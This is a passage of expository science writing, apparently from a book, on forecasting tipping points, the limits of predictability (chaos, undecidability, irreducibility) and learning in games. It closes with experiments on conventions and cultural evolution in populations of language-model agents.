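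A simpler version of the alarm leaves out types that don't exist yet. When a new type passes a certain number of agents, the method recalculates the stability of the configuration with that type included. A positive eigenvalue sets off the alarm. Preliminary results suggested that this version is about as accurate as the one based on Q. The method is presented by Piovani and colleagues as needing only observable data, but the stability check still requires the relations among the types present. An outsider without any matrix could watch for rare types that suddenly start to multiply.

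Ecologists already use a sign of this kind. Hastings and colleagues describe kelp forests that sea urchins can graze down to bare rock. Small bare patches appear first and are a clear warning that the forest may disappear over a larger area.

The usefulness of these alarms depends on what people can do in response. A lead of five generations, for example, helps only those who can act within that time. Du Plessis and colleagues, who write mainly about climate, argue that nobody can judge a warning without a time limit, since "a collapse is coming" can never turn out to be wrong. They also point out that false alarms and missed events do different amounts of harm. If a precaution has no drawbacks, people should take it without waiting for a warning. If it has serious drawbacks, a few false alarms may do more harm than the warnings prevent and destroy trust in the system.

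### Forecasting when

In principle, critical slowing down can be used to predict when a gradually weakening state will end. In the example at the start of this section, the recovery rate is 2√r, so its square, 4r, falls in a straight line if r falls steadily. If the square is 1.0 now and 0.6 in ten years, the line reaches zero, where the state ends, 25 years from now. This prediction works only if r keeps falling at the same speed and no large disturbance ends the state early.

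Masuda, in *Predicting Tipping Points in Complex Systems*, notes that it is easier to find a sign that a shift is near than to predict when it will come, and that the usual signs can be unreliable in networks. He was introducing *Early Predictor for the Onset of Critical Transitions in Networked Dynamical Systems* (2024), in which Liu, Zhang and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate the threshold directly. The threshold is the value of the changing condition, such as the grazing rate, at which the transition will occur. The model estimates it from 20 successive measurements from each node. Although the model is a type of graph neural network, they gave it no information about the links between nodes.

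They trained and tested it separately on three simulated systems. The errors below are fractions of the full range over which the condition varied. For comparison, the last column shows the error from always guessing the middle of the range of true thresholds, assuming those thresholds were evenly spread.

| System | Number of nodes | Mean error | Error from guessing the middle |
|---|---|---|---|
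| Oscillators that fall into step | 65–135 | 0.022 | 0.175 |
| Vegetation under grazing | 5–400 | 0.007 | 0.095 |
| Neurons that stop firing | 300–700 | 0.013 | 0.115 |

So the network had learned much more than the typical threshold. Its predictions also stayed accurate when data were missing. In the neuron system, hiding 81% of the nodes made little difference, and with 99% hidden the mean error was still below 0.039, even for early predictions.

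These tests used only data leading up to a transition, so they measure how well the network locates a threshold, not whether it can detect that one exists. Predicting when a system will reach the threshold also requires knowing the present conditions and how fast they are changing.

To test the network on a real system, Liu and colleagues trained it on simulations and then adjusted it using tree cover in two districts of Central Africa, where forest gives way abruptly to savanna as rainfall decreases. In two areas of a third district, the network estimated the critical rainfall with errors of 0.008 and 0.016. This is encouraging, but two areas are a very small test. The measurements also come from different latitudes on a satellite map, not from successive years, and the researchers interpolated between them to get enough points. The network therefore located an existing boundary between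 forest and savanna rather than forecasting a change in any one place. Masuda leaves transfer between networks of different sizes and dynamics to future work, and notes that some systems may not provide even 20 measurements per node.

Sevinchan, Roesch and colleagues (2026) argue in *In-context learning to predict critical transitions in dynamical systems* that earlier learned classifiers fail on systems unlike their training data. To make predictions transfer more widely, they trained a model called TipPFN on about a million artificial tasks, each with one of three standard kinds of bifurcation hidden inside a larger random system. TipPFN estimates how far a system is from its threshold, on a scale from 1 to 0, and can use up to three earlier records from the same kind of system as examples.

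Sevinchan and colleagues tested it on 12 families of models and 9 systems with real observations, including epileptic seizures, a power-grid blackout and populations of cyanobacteria. They report earlier and more accurate detection than both the classical signs and rival learned methods, averaged over 14 systems. TipPFN also detected transitions caused by conditions changing too fast, which its training did not include. (Seven of the eleven researchers work at a company, Kausable.)

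Every transition in TipPFN's training data came from moving a condition towards a threshold. In Tangled Nature the conditions never change, so there is no distance to a threshold to estimate. Success with seizures or blackouts is therefore little evidence that the method could anticipate a new type. Hastings and colleagues consider deep learning promising, including for rapid changes in conditions, but find that existing warning methods deal almost exclusively with bifurcations under weak noise. They suggest that the biggest challenge now may be to extend these methods to transitions with other causes, such as rare large disturbances and long stays near states that were never stable.

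### Forecasting what follows

A weakening state recovers more slowly in some directions than in others, and the direction of slowest recovery can indicate where the system will go. Suppose two pollinators each recover from a disturbance at a rate of 1, but also help each other, with a strength of 0.9, through the plants they share. If both are below their usual numbers, each slows the other's recovery, and they recover at a rate of 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. If one is above and the other below, they recover at a rate of 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. Under random disturbances, the variance of their joint fluctuations is 19 times that of the differences between them. If the strength of the help increases to 1, the joint recovery rate reaches zero and the two are likely to collapse together.

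If the two instead compete with a strength of 0.9, the slow direction is that in which one gains and the other loses. An observer could use the fluctuations alone to distinguish these cases long before either transition.

Lever, van de Leemput and colleagues (2019), in *Foreseeing the future of mutualistic communities beyond collapse*, tested this idea on simulated communities of plants and pollinators. They gradually changed how much each species benefited from each of its partners until the community reached a tipping point. Before that point, they found the direction in which the pollinators' numbers varied most, and used the asymmetry of the fluctuations to predict which way the community would move along it. This gave each species a score, negative for an expected loss and positive for an expected gain. They counted a forecast as accurate if its direction was closer to the actual change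 than 99% of random directions and the asymmetry also pointed the right way.

Without competition between species of the same kind, nearly 100% of the forecasts were accurate. With the strongest competition they tested, about 50% were. Strong competition often led to oscillations or chaos after the tipping point, and chance then decided where the community ended up. When Lever and colleagues repeated the same run five times, it could end in several different states. (Fewer than 1% of randomly generated communities with such strong competition were stable to begin with.)

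The method also missed chain reactions at low to intermediate levels of competition. It correctly indicated which species would collapse first, but not the further collapses that followed and often destroyed the whole community. In those cases, it usually gave negative scores to many species, about 7 out of 10 on average. Lever and colleagues suggest using the number of species with negative scores as a separate warning of total collapse.

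All these results come from simulated data, usually with long records for every species, and shorter records made the forecasts less accurate. The method also requires the later state to contain the same species in different numbers. In Tangled Nature, the next core may contain types that had no agents when the old one began to fail. The fluctuations of the old core might show which residents are likely to decline together, but they can't identify the types that will replace them.

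## What can be computed from the rules

Warning signs come from observing a system. With the complete rules as well, including the relations of types that have not yet appeared, someone might be able to work out the system's future directly, but four obstacles can prevent this. Each obstacle prevents different questions from being answered, so a remedy for one may not help with another, although people often treat all four as one.

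| Obstacle | Meaning | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Chaos | Small errors in the starting point grow until they swamp the forecast | More exact measurements |
| Undecidability | No procedure gives the right answer in every case | A limit on time or memory |
| Computational irreducibility | No method is much quicker than simulation | A faster computer |
| Chance | One starting point has several possible futures | Many runs, to find the odds |

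### Chaos

One simple rule multiplies a number between 0 and 1 by ten and drops whatever is in front of the decimal point. Each step deletes the first digit after the decimal point, so 0.27182818 becomes 0.7182818 and then 0.182818. Two numbers that differ only in the eighth decimal place will differ in the first after seven steps.

Someone who knows the starting number exactly can still easily forecast the result of a million steps without carrying them out. For example, 1/7 is 0.142857142857…, which repeats every six digits. A million steps delete 166,666 complete repeats and four more digits, leaving 0.571428…, or 4/7.

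Moore (1990), in *Unpredictability and Undecidability in Dynamical Systems*, made this point about the horseshoe map, a standard example of chaos that stretches and folds a region of the plane. With suitable labels for the points in the region, the map too only shifts a string of digits. Predicting it t steps ahead requires knowing about t digits of the starting point, but after that it only requires looking up the right digit.

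### Undecidability

A Turing machine is an idealized computer in which a box with a fixed number of internal states moves along an endless tape, reading and rewriting one symbol at a time. Alan Turing proved that no procedure can determine, for every machine and every starting tape, whether the machine will halt. Moore gives the example of a machine that searches for a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem and halts only if it finds one. When he wrote, nobody had proved the theorem, so predicting whether the machine would halt meant solving a problem that had been open for more than 300 years.

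Moore then showed that smooth motion can be just as unpredictable. In his version of the digit-shifting map, a fixed table rewrites a few digits near the decimal point before each shift and decides whether the shift goes left or right. With a suitable table, the map simulates a given Turing machine. No procedure can then tell for every starting point whether it will ever enter a certain region, even if the forecaster knows the point exactly. Better measurements would therefore not solve the problem, even though errors in these maps typically grow more slowly than in a chaotic system.

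A single particle bouncing between a finite number of curved mirrors can follow such a map. Moore calls his examples "somewhat contrived". He thinks it plausible that three bodies moving under gravity are equally complex, but he doesn't prove it.

Undecidability requires something infinite, such as an endless tape or a position with endlessly many digits. A ring of 100 cells, each 0 or 1, has only about 10³⁰ possible states. Under a fixed rule it must start repeating itself within that many steps, and running it until then would answer every question about its future. That would take far too long in practice, but the questions are still decidable. The same is true of any simulation on a real computer, because its memory is finite.

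### Computational irreducibility

Stephen Wolfram introduced this idea in the 1980s. In *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics* (Wolfram 1985), he argues that a shortcut works only if the forecaster can do more sophisticated computations than the system. The digit-shifting map allows a shortcut, because a forecaster who knows that the digits repeat every six places needs only a little arithmetic to jump ahead a million steps. But some systems can do any computation a computer can. No forecaster can have an advantage over such a system in general, so the only way to find out what it will do is to run it.

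Wolfram's main examples are cellular automata, which consist of cells that all change by the same local rule, as in the Game of Life. The simplest have a single row of cells, each 0 or 1, and a cell's next value depends only on its current value and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules. Under rule 110, a cell becomes 1 unless all three cells are 1, or the cell and its right-hand neighbour are both 0. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004), Israeli and Goldenfeld described it as the only one of the 256 they knew to have been proved irreducible. The proof rules out only a general short cut, so some cases are still easy to predict. For example, a row of all 0s never changes under rule 110.

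An irreducible system need not be undecidable. One can learn its state after a million steps by running it for a million steps. Undecidability arises for questions without a time limit, such as whether a pattern will ever die out.

Researchers had already proved that some cellular automata can carry out any computation. Wolfram only "strongly suspected" this of a whole class of automata that mix order and disorder, and he expected most random-looking ones to be irreducible too. He calls the claim that irreducibility is common in physics the "thesis" of the paper. He supports it by pointing out that researchers study many systems only by simulation, but as with the R pentomino, this may just mean that nobody has found a short cut.

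### Chance

In the earlier example of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, we can compute from the rules that a single tit-for-tat player among 99 defectors has about a 4% chance of taking over. The rules don't determine whether a particular mutant will succeed, and better measurements or a faster computer would not help predict this.

Simulated chance is different because it comes from a random number generator. Anyone who knows the generator's starting value can reproduce a run exactly. The remaining problem is at most irreducibility, meaning that finding out what happens may still require repeating the whole run.

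### Games that imitate other systems

The replicator equation is simple but can produce very complicated behaviour. A strategy's growth depends only on its payoffs against the current mix of strategies. Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras (2021) proved in *Learning in Matrix Games can be Arbitrarily Complex* that, with the right payoffs, the equation can approximate almost any smooth system to any chosen precision and for any chosen length of time.

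Their example is the Lorenz system, a famous case of chaos with three variables:

- dx/dt = 10(y − x)
- dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y
- dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

They first add a constant to each variable so that all three stay positive. The growth rate of x relative to its size is then 10(y/x − 1), which depends only on the ratio y/x. They then give this ratio its own strategy. A ratio's relative growth rate is the difference between those of its two parts, so the new strategy's growth rate is built from the same kinds of term. Once every such term has a strategy, each growth rate is a weighted sum of the amounts of the strategies, which is the form of a payoff. The resulting game has 11 strategies, and its play follows the Lorenz system exactly, in different coordinates. If a system's equations don't already have a suitable form, Andrade and colleagues first approximate them with polynomials.

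In the long run, players in this game still earn on average at least as much as they would have earned from the best single strategy in hindsight. High average earnings are therefore no evidence that play has settled.

A year later, the same three researchers proved that the replicator equation can simulate any Turing machine (*No-Regret Learning in Games is Turing Complete*, Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras 2022). For some games, it is therefore undecidable whether play from a given start will ever reach a given set of states. They point out that whether play reaches an equilibrium is a question of this kind.

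Their construction is far removed from ordinary games. About 10¹⁷ strategies are enough for it to work, although they think the true requirement is probably lower. It also treats time as continuous and lets the shares take any value. A population of 100 agents with three strategies has only 5,151 possible mixes, so which of them it can reach is decidable. Andrade and colleagues showed that a common learning rule that moves in steps can imitate a Turing machine for a limited number of steps. Whether it can do so without limit remains open.

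### A game that no learning rule can settle

Other theorems concern whether players can learn to reach a Nash equilibrium. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) studies the following game, in which each player chooses A, B or C. The row player's payoff comes first.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **B** | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
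| **C** | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

With the row player's move written first, the equilibria in which neither player randomizes are AA, AC, BC, BB, CB and CA. Each differs from the next in only one player's move, and that player earns the same with either move, so any mixture of the two moves is also an equilibrium. CA is connected to AA in the same way, so the equilibria form a closed loop.

Milionis and colleagues use a strict test of convergence. A learning rule passes only if the equilibria are the only states that play can keep returning to, even when a tiny error is allowed at every step. To pass in this game, a rule would have to draw every possible combination of mixed strategies to the loop of equilibria. But the space of combinations is solid and the loop has a hole in the middle, and a solid space cannot be shrunk onto such a loop without tearing. The proof therefore rules out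 every learning rule that is continuous, involves no chance and depends only on the players' current strategies.

Exact ties in the payoffs create the loop, and almost any small change to the payoffs would break it. But the theorem still applies if players aim only for approximate equilibria, where each player may be up to about 0.09 short of the best possible payoff (on a scale from 0 to 1). For a smaller tolerance, it also applies to all games close enough to this one.

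For games without such ties, there is a learning rule that passes the strict test for exact equilibria. Under this rule, the players move straight towards one chosen equilibrium from wherever they are, slowing to a stop at any equilibrium. But this is hardly learning, because someone has to find the chosen equilibrium first, and computer scientists believe that no efficient method can find one in every game.

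Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, argue that this computational difficulty is the real barrier. They describe a second, more elaborate family of rules that also reaches equilibrium in games without ties, and show that its individual steps are also too hard to compute, on standard assumptions. They conjecture that the same is true of every rule that always reaches an equilibrium. This is difficult to prove because a rule with easy steps could still take an enormous number of them, so it would not necessarily give a fast way to find equilibria. They also give reasons to think the usual method of proof will fail.

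### Worst cases and ordinary cases

These theorems show that certain games exist, but not how common they are. Andrade and colleagues note that undecidability may not occur in specific games. Biggar and colleagues mention several classes of game in which some learning rules reach equilibrium, including potential games and two-player zero-sum games. The impossibility theorem does not cover rules that involve chance, and Milionis and colleagues acknowledge that some of these almost certainly reach an approximate equilibrium.

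Only sampling can show what typical games are like. Pangallo and colleagues' random games, described earlier, suggest that learning often fails to settle when there are many moves and the players compete. But failing to settle is a much weaker property than undecidability, and play that never settles can still be predictable. For example, rock-paper-scissors never settles when losses are larger than wins, but anyone who knows the starting shares can calculate the takeovers.

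The worst-case results rule out a forecasting method that works for every game, so a forecaster has to use something particular about the game at hand. Andrade and colleagues similarly conclude that people who build learning systems should design the game as carefully as the learning algorithm.

### A predictable description of a complicated system

Forecasters rarely need every detail. Israeli and Goldenfeld asked whether a complicated cellular automaton could have a simpler large-scale description that is still exact. Let f be the detailed rule, g the simpler rule, and C the operation that turns a detailed state a into a large-scale one. They required that for every starting state,

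C(f applied T × t times to a) = g applied t times to C(a),

where T is the number of detailed steps in one large-scale step. Running the detailed system and then summarizing it must give the same result as summarizing first and running the simpler system.

One of their examples is rule 146, which produces patterns that look random. A cell becomes 1 if the cell and its neighbours read 111, 100 or 001, and 0 otherwise. Each block of three cells in the row is summarised by a single digit, which is 1 if the block reads 111 and 0 otherwise. The table shows a short run in which all cells beyond the edges are 0.

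| Step | Cells under rule 146 | Large-scale description |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 000 111 111 111 000 | 0 1 1 1 0 |
| 1 | 001 011 111 110 100 | |
| 2 | 010 001 111 100 010 | |
| 3 | 101 010 111 010 101 | 0 0 1 0 0 |

The large-scale description follows rule 128, under which a cell stays 1 only if it and both neighbours are 1. Each large-scale step corresponds to three steps of rule 146.

This works because three 1s in a row can come only from five 1s in a row. If three adjacent cells all become 1, each cell and its two neighbours must form a trio that produces a 1. If the first trio is 100, the second starts with 00 and has to be 001. The third then starts with 01, and no such trio produces a 1. If the first trio is 001, the second starts with 01 and fails for the same reason. All three trios must therefore have been 111. Solid stretches of 1s thus shrink by one cell at each end per step, whatever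 happens around them.

Rule 128 can be predicted without simulation, because a block is full after t large-scale steps only if it and the t blocks on either side were full at the start. If each cell starts as 0 or 1 at random, a given block is full after nine detailed steps only if 21 adjacent cells all started as 1, a chance of about one in two million. The large-scale description therefore soon becomes 0 almost everywhere. It is correct, but it leaves out most of what rule 146 does.

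Israeli and Goldenfeld found such descriptions for 240 of the 256 rules, though some were no easier to predict than the original rule. They don't know whether the other 16, including rule 30, have no such descriptions or whether they didn't search far enough. Even rule 110 has a predictable description, but it is trivial. Rule 110 never produces the pattern 01010, so a description that marks each block of five cells as 1 if it is 01010 and 0 otherwise contains only 0s after the initial state.

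Nobody had proved rule 146 irreducible, so the strongest evidence that irreducible systems can be usefully predictable is an artificial example. Israeli and Goldenfeld imagine an automaton in which each cell holds a letter that follows rule 110 and a digit that follows rule 128. The whole automaton is irreducible, but someone interested only in the digits can predict them. A later paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, raises the question of whether undecidable systems can be usefully predictable.

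### When a large-scale description is self-contained

The condition behind these examples applies to many systems besides cellular automata. If two detailed states have the same large-scale description now, they must have the same description one large-scale step later. Otherwise the description leaves out something that affects the next description. In a system with chance, each possible next description must have the same probability from either state.

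By this test, a list of the number of agents of each type is a self-contained description of the Tangled Nature model. Agents of the same type are interchangeable, so the probabilities of the next list depend only on the current one. The total population is not a self-contained description, because in the earlier example the total was the same in all three cases when the mutant appeared, but whether it then rose or fell depended on the mutant's effect on the residents.

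The strength of the core in the Jain-Krishna model, λ₁, also fails the test. Two networks can both have a λ₁ of 1, but if each loses its core, a dormant loop may take over in one while the other crashes completely. In both models, a summary that works well during a quiet period can fail at a transition because it leaves out the rare types or peripheral loops that determine what happens next.

Some descriptions are nearly self-contained. One example is a record of only whether the ball has escaped the dip. This record omits the ball's height, which affects how likely it is to escape soon. But the ball spends almost all its time near the bottom, so its chance of escaping hardly changes from one moment to the next. A metastable system can often be treated like this, as a few long-lived states with a small, steady probability of switching between them.

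### Stability as a settled distribution

A Markov chain is a system that moves between states with fixed probabilities that depend only on its present state. De Wilde and Briscoe (2011), in *Stability of Evolving Multi-Agent Systems*, use Markov chains to define stability for populations of evolving agents. They call a system stable if the probability of finding it in each state approaches a fixed value over time. Under this definition, a system that switches between two configurations forever can be stable.

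Suppose the configurations are A and B. At each step, the system switches from A to B with probability a, and from B to A with probability b. In the long run, the probability of finding it in A is

b/(a + b).

Each step multiplies the difference between the current probability of A and its long-run value by 1 − a − b. With a = 0.001 and b = 0.004, the long-run probability of A is 80%, whichever configuration came first.

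This gives almost no information about when the next switch will happen. A system in A stays there for 1,000 steps on average, but it has a 10% chance of leaving within about 105 steps and a 10% chance of still being there after 2,300. As with the ball in the dip, the time already spent in A does not change these odds.

Now make both switches a thousand times rarer.

| | Faster chain | Slower chain |
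|---|---|---|
| Probability of switching from A to B | 0.001 | 0.000001 |
| Probability of switching from B to A | 0.004 | 0.000004 |
| Long-run probability of A | 80% | 80% |
| Probability of A after 1,000 steps, starting in B | 79.5% | 0.4% |
| Probability of A after a million steps, starting in B | 80% | 79.5% |

Both chains have the same long-run distribution, but it can't be used to forecast the next thousand steps of the slower chain. De Wilde and Briscoe suggest estimating expected damage from this distribution by multiplying the probability of each bad state by the damage it causes. If B causes 10 units of damage per step, the long-run average is 2 units per step for both chains. But if the slower chain starts in B, the damage will be almost 10 units per step for the first thousand steps.

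Slow switching can also make a system look more stable than it is. De Wilde and Briscoe measure instability by how widely the long-run probabilities are spread over the N possible states:

δ = −Σ p log_N p.

The measure δ is 0 if the system always ends up in the same state and 1 if all states are equally likely. It was applied to simulated software agents that evolve to match a user's request. Over 10,000 runs, every population contained an agent with the best possible fitness after generation 482, so generation 1,000 was used to stand for infinite time. δ was 0 for mutation rates up to 60% and close to 0.5 for rates of 80% or more. It was also 0 without mutation, when the populations were stuck at a best fitness between a twentieth and a tenth of the maximum.

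Generation 1,000 was a reasonable choice for agents that had finished improving by generation 482, but it would be badly misleading for the slower chain. If every run started in B, δ would be about 0.04 after 1,000 steps, although its long-run value is 0.72.

In the Tangled Nature model, any population could die out through an unlucky series of deaths, and an extinct population never recovers. The long-run distribution therefore puts all its probability on extinction, whatever the relations between types. With about a thousand agents, however, extinction would take so long that this result has no bearing on any actual run.

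Questions with a time limit, such as how long a core of a given age is likely to last, are more useful. Becker and Sibani could estimate this, but they needed cores from simulated runs as well as the rules.

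## Populations of language-model agents

Agents in the models described so far follow rules short enough to write down. A language-model agent consists of a language model, such as Claude or GPT, a written prompt that sets its task and usually a record of its recent experience. Nobody can write out its responses as a payoff table, so researchers have to run these agents together to see how they affect one another. The language models are themselves the players here, whereas in Core War a language model only wrote the competing programs. The simplest lasting pattern they can form is a convention, a behaviour that each agent prefers because most others follow it.

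### How a convention tips

Suppose that everyone in an office can be reached by telephone, and some people also use a messaging app. When two colleagues need to talk, each picks one of the two. The app is worth 4 if the other person picks it too and nothing otherwise. The telephone is worth 3 whatever the other person prefers. If a share p of colleagues pick the app, the app is worth 4p on average, so switching to it pays when

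4p > 3, or p > 3/4.

More generally, let a and b be the payoffs to option A against A and against B, and let c and d be the payoffs to option B against the same two. A is the better choice when pa + (1 − p)b is greater than pc + (1 − p)d, which means

p > (d − b)/(a − b − c + d).

This formula gave the threshold of 1/17 for tit for tat among defectors. In the office, everyone would be better off if they all used the app, but it displaces the telephone only if more than 75% of people use it, while 25% is enough for the telephone to displace the app.

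In 1993 the economist H. Peyton Young published a theory of how a population can cross such a threshold without anyone planning it, which he reviews in *The Evolution of Social Norms* (2015). In the theory, agents see only a sample of what others have done recently. They usually choose the best reply to that sample, but occasionally they do something else, by mistake or as an experiment.

Suppose each office worker decides by looking at ten recent choices and makes a mistake 1% of the time. If everyone uses the telephone, a worker will switch on purpose only after seeing at least eight choices of the app. The chance that eight particular choices are all mistakes is one in 10¹⁶. If everyone uses the app, three choices of the telephone are enough, and the corresponding chance is one in a million. Leaving the telephone is roughly ten billion times less likely than leaving the app, so over a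 long enough period the office will use the telephone almost all the time. Young calls such a state stochastically stable. Mailath, Kandori and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, also found that continual mutations drastically reduce the number of equilibria that survive in the long run.

To overturn a convention, mistakes have to occur close together, because agents forget old ones. Once enough of them coincide, the agents who see them deliberately switch conventions, and others follow. A convention that has lasted for a century is no more likely to end soon than a new one. The theory predicts which convention should prevail in the long run, but Young notes that it does not directly predict how quickly a population will settle on one. The speed depends on how often people deviate.

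His historical examples include foot binding, which was normal in China for centuries and then almost disappeared within a generation. The timing fits the theory but would also fit an outside cause. Experiments allow more control. In one that Young describes, pairs of people saw a picture of a face, each suggested a name for it, and they earned a reward if the names matched. When anyone could meet anyone else, one name had displaced all the others by round 24 of a typical trial. When people met only their four nearest neighbours on a ring, several local names survived side by side.

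### Agreeing on a name

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had language models play a similar game. A population was usually 24 copies of one model. At each step, two agents each picked a letter from a list of ten, shuffled every time. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent's prompt included its last five games but not the fact that it belonged to a population.

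Each population came to agree on one letter. With three of the four models, this happened by round 15, while populations of the oldest model, Llama 2, took longer. Populations also agreed when they had 200 agents, and when the agents could choose from all 26 letters.

The letters were equally good, so each should have won about as often as the others, but some won far more often. To find out why, Ashery and colleagues reduced the choice to two letters, Q and M. They recorded which letter an agent chose when it had no memory, and which letter the population ended up with in each of 40 runs. They then tested how stable a population's convention was by adding committed agents, which always played the other letter.

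| Model | First choices of M | Runs that ended on M | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48.7% | 40 of 40 | 6 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Llama 3.1 | 50.8% | 40 of 40 | 10 of 24 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 | 5 of 24 | 5 of 24 |
| Llama 2 | 50.1% | 36 of 40 | 16 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

None of the models showed a statistically significant preference on its first choice, but three of them nearly always settled on M. The result for Claude is much weaker, since a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as 26 to 14 about 8% of the time.

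The bias appears once agents have a history. After one game, a Llama 3.1 agent almost always repeats a letter that matched and drops one that didn't. After two failures, it treats the two letters less evenly. An agent that played M and then Q, and met the opposite letter both times, returns to M 85% of the time. An agent that played Q and then M, and also failed both times, returns to Q only 45% of the time. This difference makes M slightly more common, so agents that play M match more often and keep playing it.

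Ashery and colleagues conclude that one cannot easily deduce the collective bias from isolated agents. That is true of agents without a memory, but the asymmetry is a property of the individual agent, and a researcher could find it by giving one agent invented histories. Testing a single agent doesn't show how often each history will occur, however. Averaged over all possible histories with two letters, Llama 3.1 leaned towards Q in the second round, but M won every run. This is close to Bedau's weak emergence, because the researchers had to simulate the population to find the outcome.

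### How a minority can overturn a convention

With gains of 100 and losses of 50, the formula above gives a threshold of one half. Yet five committed agents in 24, or 21%, were enough to change the convention among Claude agents, partly because the agents had short memories.

Suppose that every ordinary agent follows the majority of the last five choices it met, and that 20% of a large population always plays Q. By chance, about 6% of ordinary agents will have met Q at least three times in five. They now play Q too, which raises its share to about 25%. Chance majorities for Q then become more common, so its share rises to 28%, then 31%, 34% and 38%, and eventually Q takes over. If only 10% of the population is committed to Q, its share levels off at about 11%. The committed share needed for Q to take over is about one in six. A longer memory would move this threshold towards one half, because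 chance majorities would become rarer.

The measured figures range from 0 to 67%, so the models don't all follow this simple rule. In three of the four models, M was harder to overturn than Q. After two games, Llama 3.1 agents that had seen only M played Q about 0.1% of the time, while those that had seen only Q played M about 1% of the time. In Young's basic theory every mistake is equally likely, but these agents made more mistakes under the weaker convention, Q.

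Differences between the models are harder to interpret. The Llama 3 populations were twice as large as the others and had a memory of three games instead of five, and the researchers ran each test on them only three times. For the other models, they ran each test ten times but counted a convention as overturned only if this happened within 30 rounds, so a smaller group might succeed with more time.

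In all these tests, the researchers caused the change. The zero in the table is a partial exception, because Llama 3.1 populations that started with everyone playing Q moved to M without any committed agents. But the researchers had set that starting state, and the populations left it immediately. Q was therefore never metastable for Llama 3.1, so the switch does not show an established convention breaking down.

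### Did the models already know the game?

The naming game has been in the scientific literature for decades, so the models' training data may include descriptions of it. Barrie and Törnberg (2025) object in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* that the same results could come from training data, without any new convention emerging.

*Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) argues that a model that recognises a game may still take the prompt literally. It also points out that the collective bias differs between models, and that language models in other games often behave differently from the people in published experiments.

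Ashery and colleagues had already repeated the experiment with pairs of random six-character strings, and with prompts written as a story or as bullet points. Populations still agreed and favoured one string over the other. Models are unlikely to have learned from their training data which of two random strings to choose, but they may well have learned to repeat what works and to expect agreement. Experiments with models trained on human writing can't easily rule that out.

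The wording of the prompt also affects agents' behavior in ways that are hard to foresee. Although the game rewards both players equally, Ashery and colleagues found that agents often treated their partner as an opponent and sometimes accepted a loss to make their partner lose too.

### Passing strategies to the next generation

Conventions in the naming game spread through experience. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, added inheritance and selection. Twelve agents played a donation game for 12 rounds, in which a donor could give up some of its resources and the recipient received twice that amount. No two agents met more than once, so a donor could not expect repayment from the recipient. But it could see what the recipient had last given, what the recipient's partner in that exchange had given before that, and so on for up to three rounds.

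The six agents with the most resources survived to the next generation. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies as advice and wrote their own. Each run lasted ten generations, with five runs for each of three models.

Average resources grew over the generations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, changed little overall with Gemini 1.5 Flash and declined with GPT-4o. In one pair of example strategies, Claude's opening donation rose from 40% in the first generation to 62% in the tenth, while GPT-4o's fell from 20% to 6%. All three models are now old, so the ranking is mainly of historical interest.

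The differences between runs of the same model are more relevant here. Cooperation grew in three of the five Claude runs. First-generation agents gave away an average of 50%, 53% and 54% in those three runs, and 44% and 47% in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that cooperation, like a convention, needs to start above some threshold. That is plausible, but the two runs in which cooperation failed to grow would have the two lowest starting values by chance one time in ten.

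In several Gemini runs, cooperation increased and then collapsed, which is the closest these experiments come to an unforced transition. The cause may be an indirect invasion, as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with agents that help everyone spreading by chance and making it possible for selfish agents to invade. Confirming this would require tracing the agents' strategies through each collapse.

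Later models may behave differently. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025) examined how models judge someone who refuses to help. Most model families are moving away from image scoring, which counts every refusal against the donor, and towards simple standing, a norm that excuses a refusal to help someone with a bad reputation. In the paper's calculations, this change supports more cooperation. But those calculations apply the language models' judgements in a mathematical model of a population, so they do not show what a society of the newer models would do over many generations.

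### Selection by bankruptcy

Vallinder and Hughes could not tell whether selection had made Claude's strategies more generous or whether Claude tended to write a more generous strategy each time it revised one. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment that separates these two explanations in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*.

Twenty agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered arithmetic questions for 25 rounds. They differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives before each task. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and went bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. When that happened, the program picked one of the five most profitable survivors, had Claude rewrite that agent's prompt "with variation", and gave the new prompt to a replacement. The agents did not know about the payments and had no memory, so they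 could not plan for them.

One market paid 100 units for any answer and fined an agent 500 for a wrong one. The other also paid 100 for any answer but charged one unit per token (a small piece of text). In a neutral version without payments, the program replaced two random agents per round with altered copies of other random agents. Each version ran ten times.

| | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round | Share of final agents from the leading founder |
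|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 | 47% |
| Charges for tokens | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 | 93% |
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 | 32% |

Neither market rewarded wrong answers, but the charge for tokens favoured brief answers, and Claude gets more sums wrong when it shows less working. In the neutral runs, accuracy rose by 29 percentage points without selection, which suggests that Vallinder and Hughes were right to worry about rewriting. With only ten runs, the rise was not statistically significant, but it suggests that rewritten prompts tend to encourage longer working. Selection in the token market had to overcome that tendency.

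Lineages displaced one another. In eight of the ten token-market runs, every final agent descended from a single founder. But these agents never met, and one agent's answers had no effect on another's earnings. They competed only to be copied when a place became free. The process therefore resembles the search for better strings in the Royal Road problem more than the coevolution in Tangled Nature.

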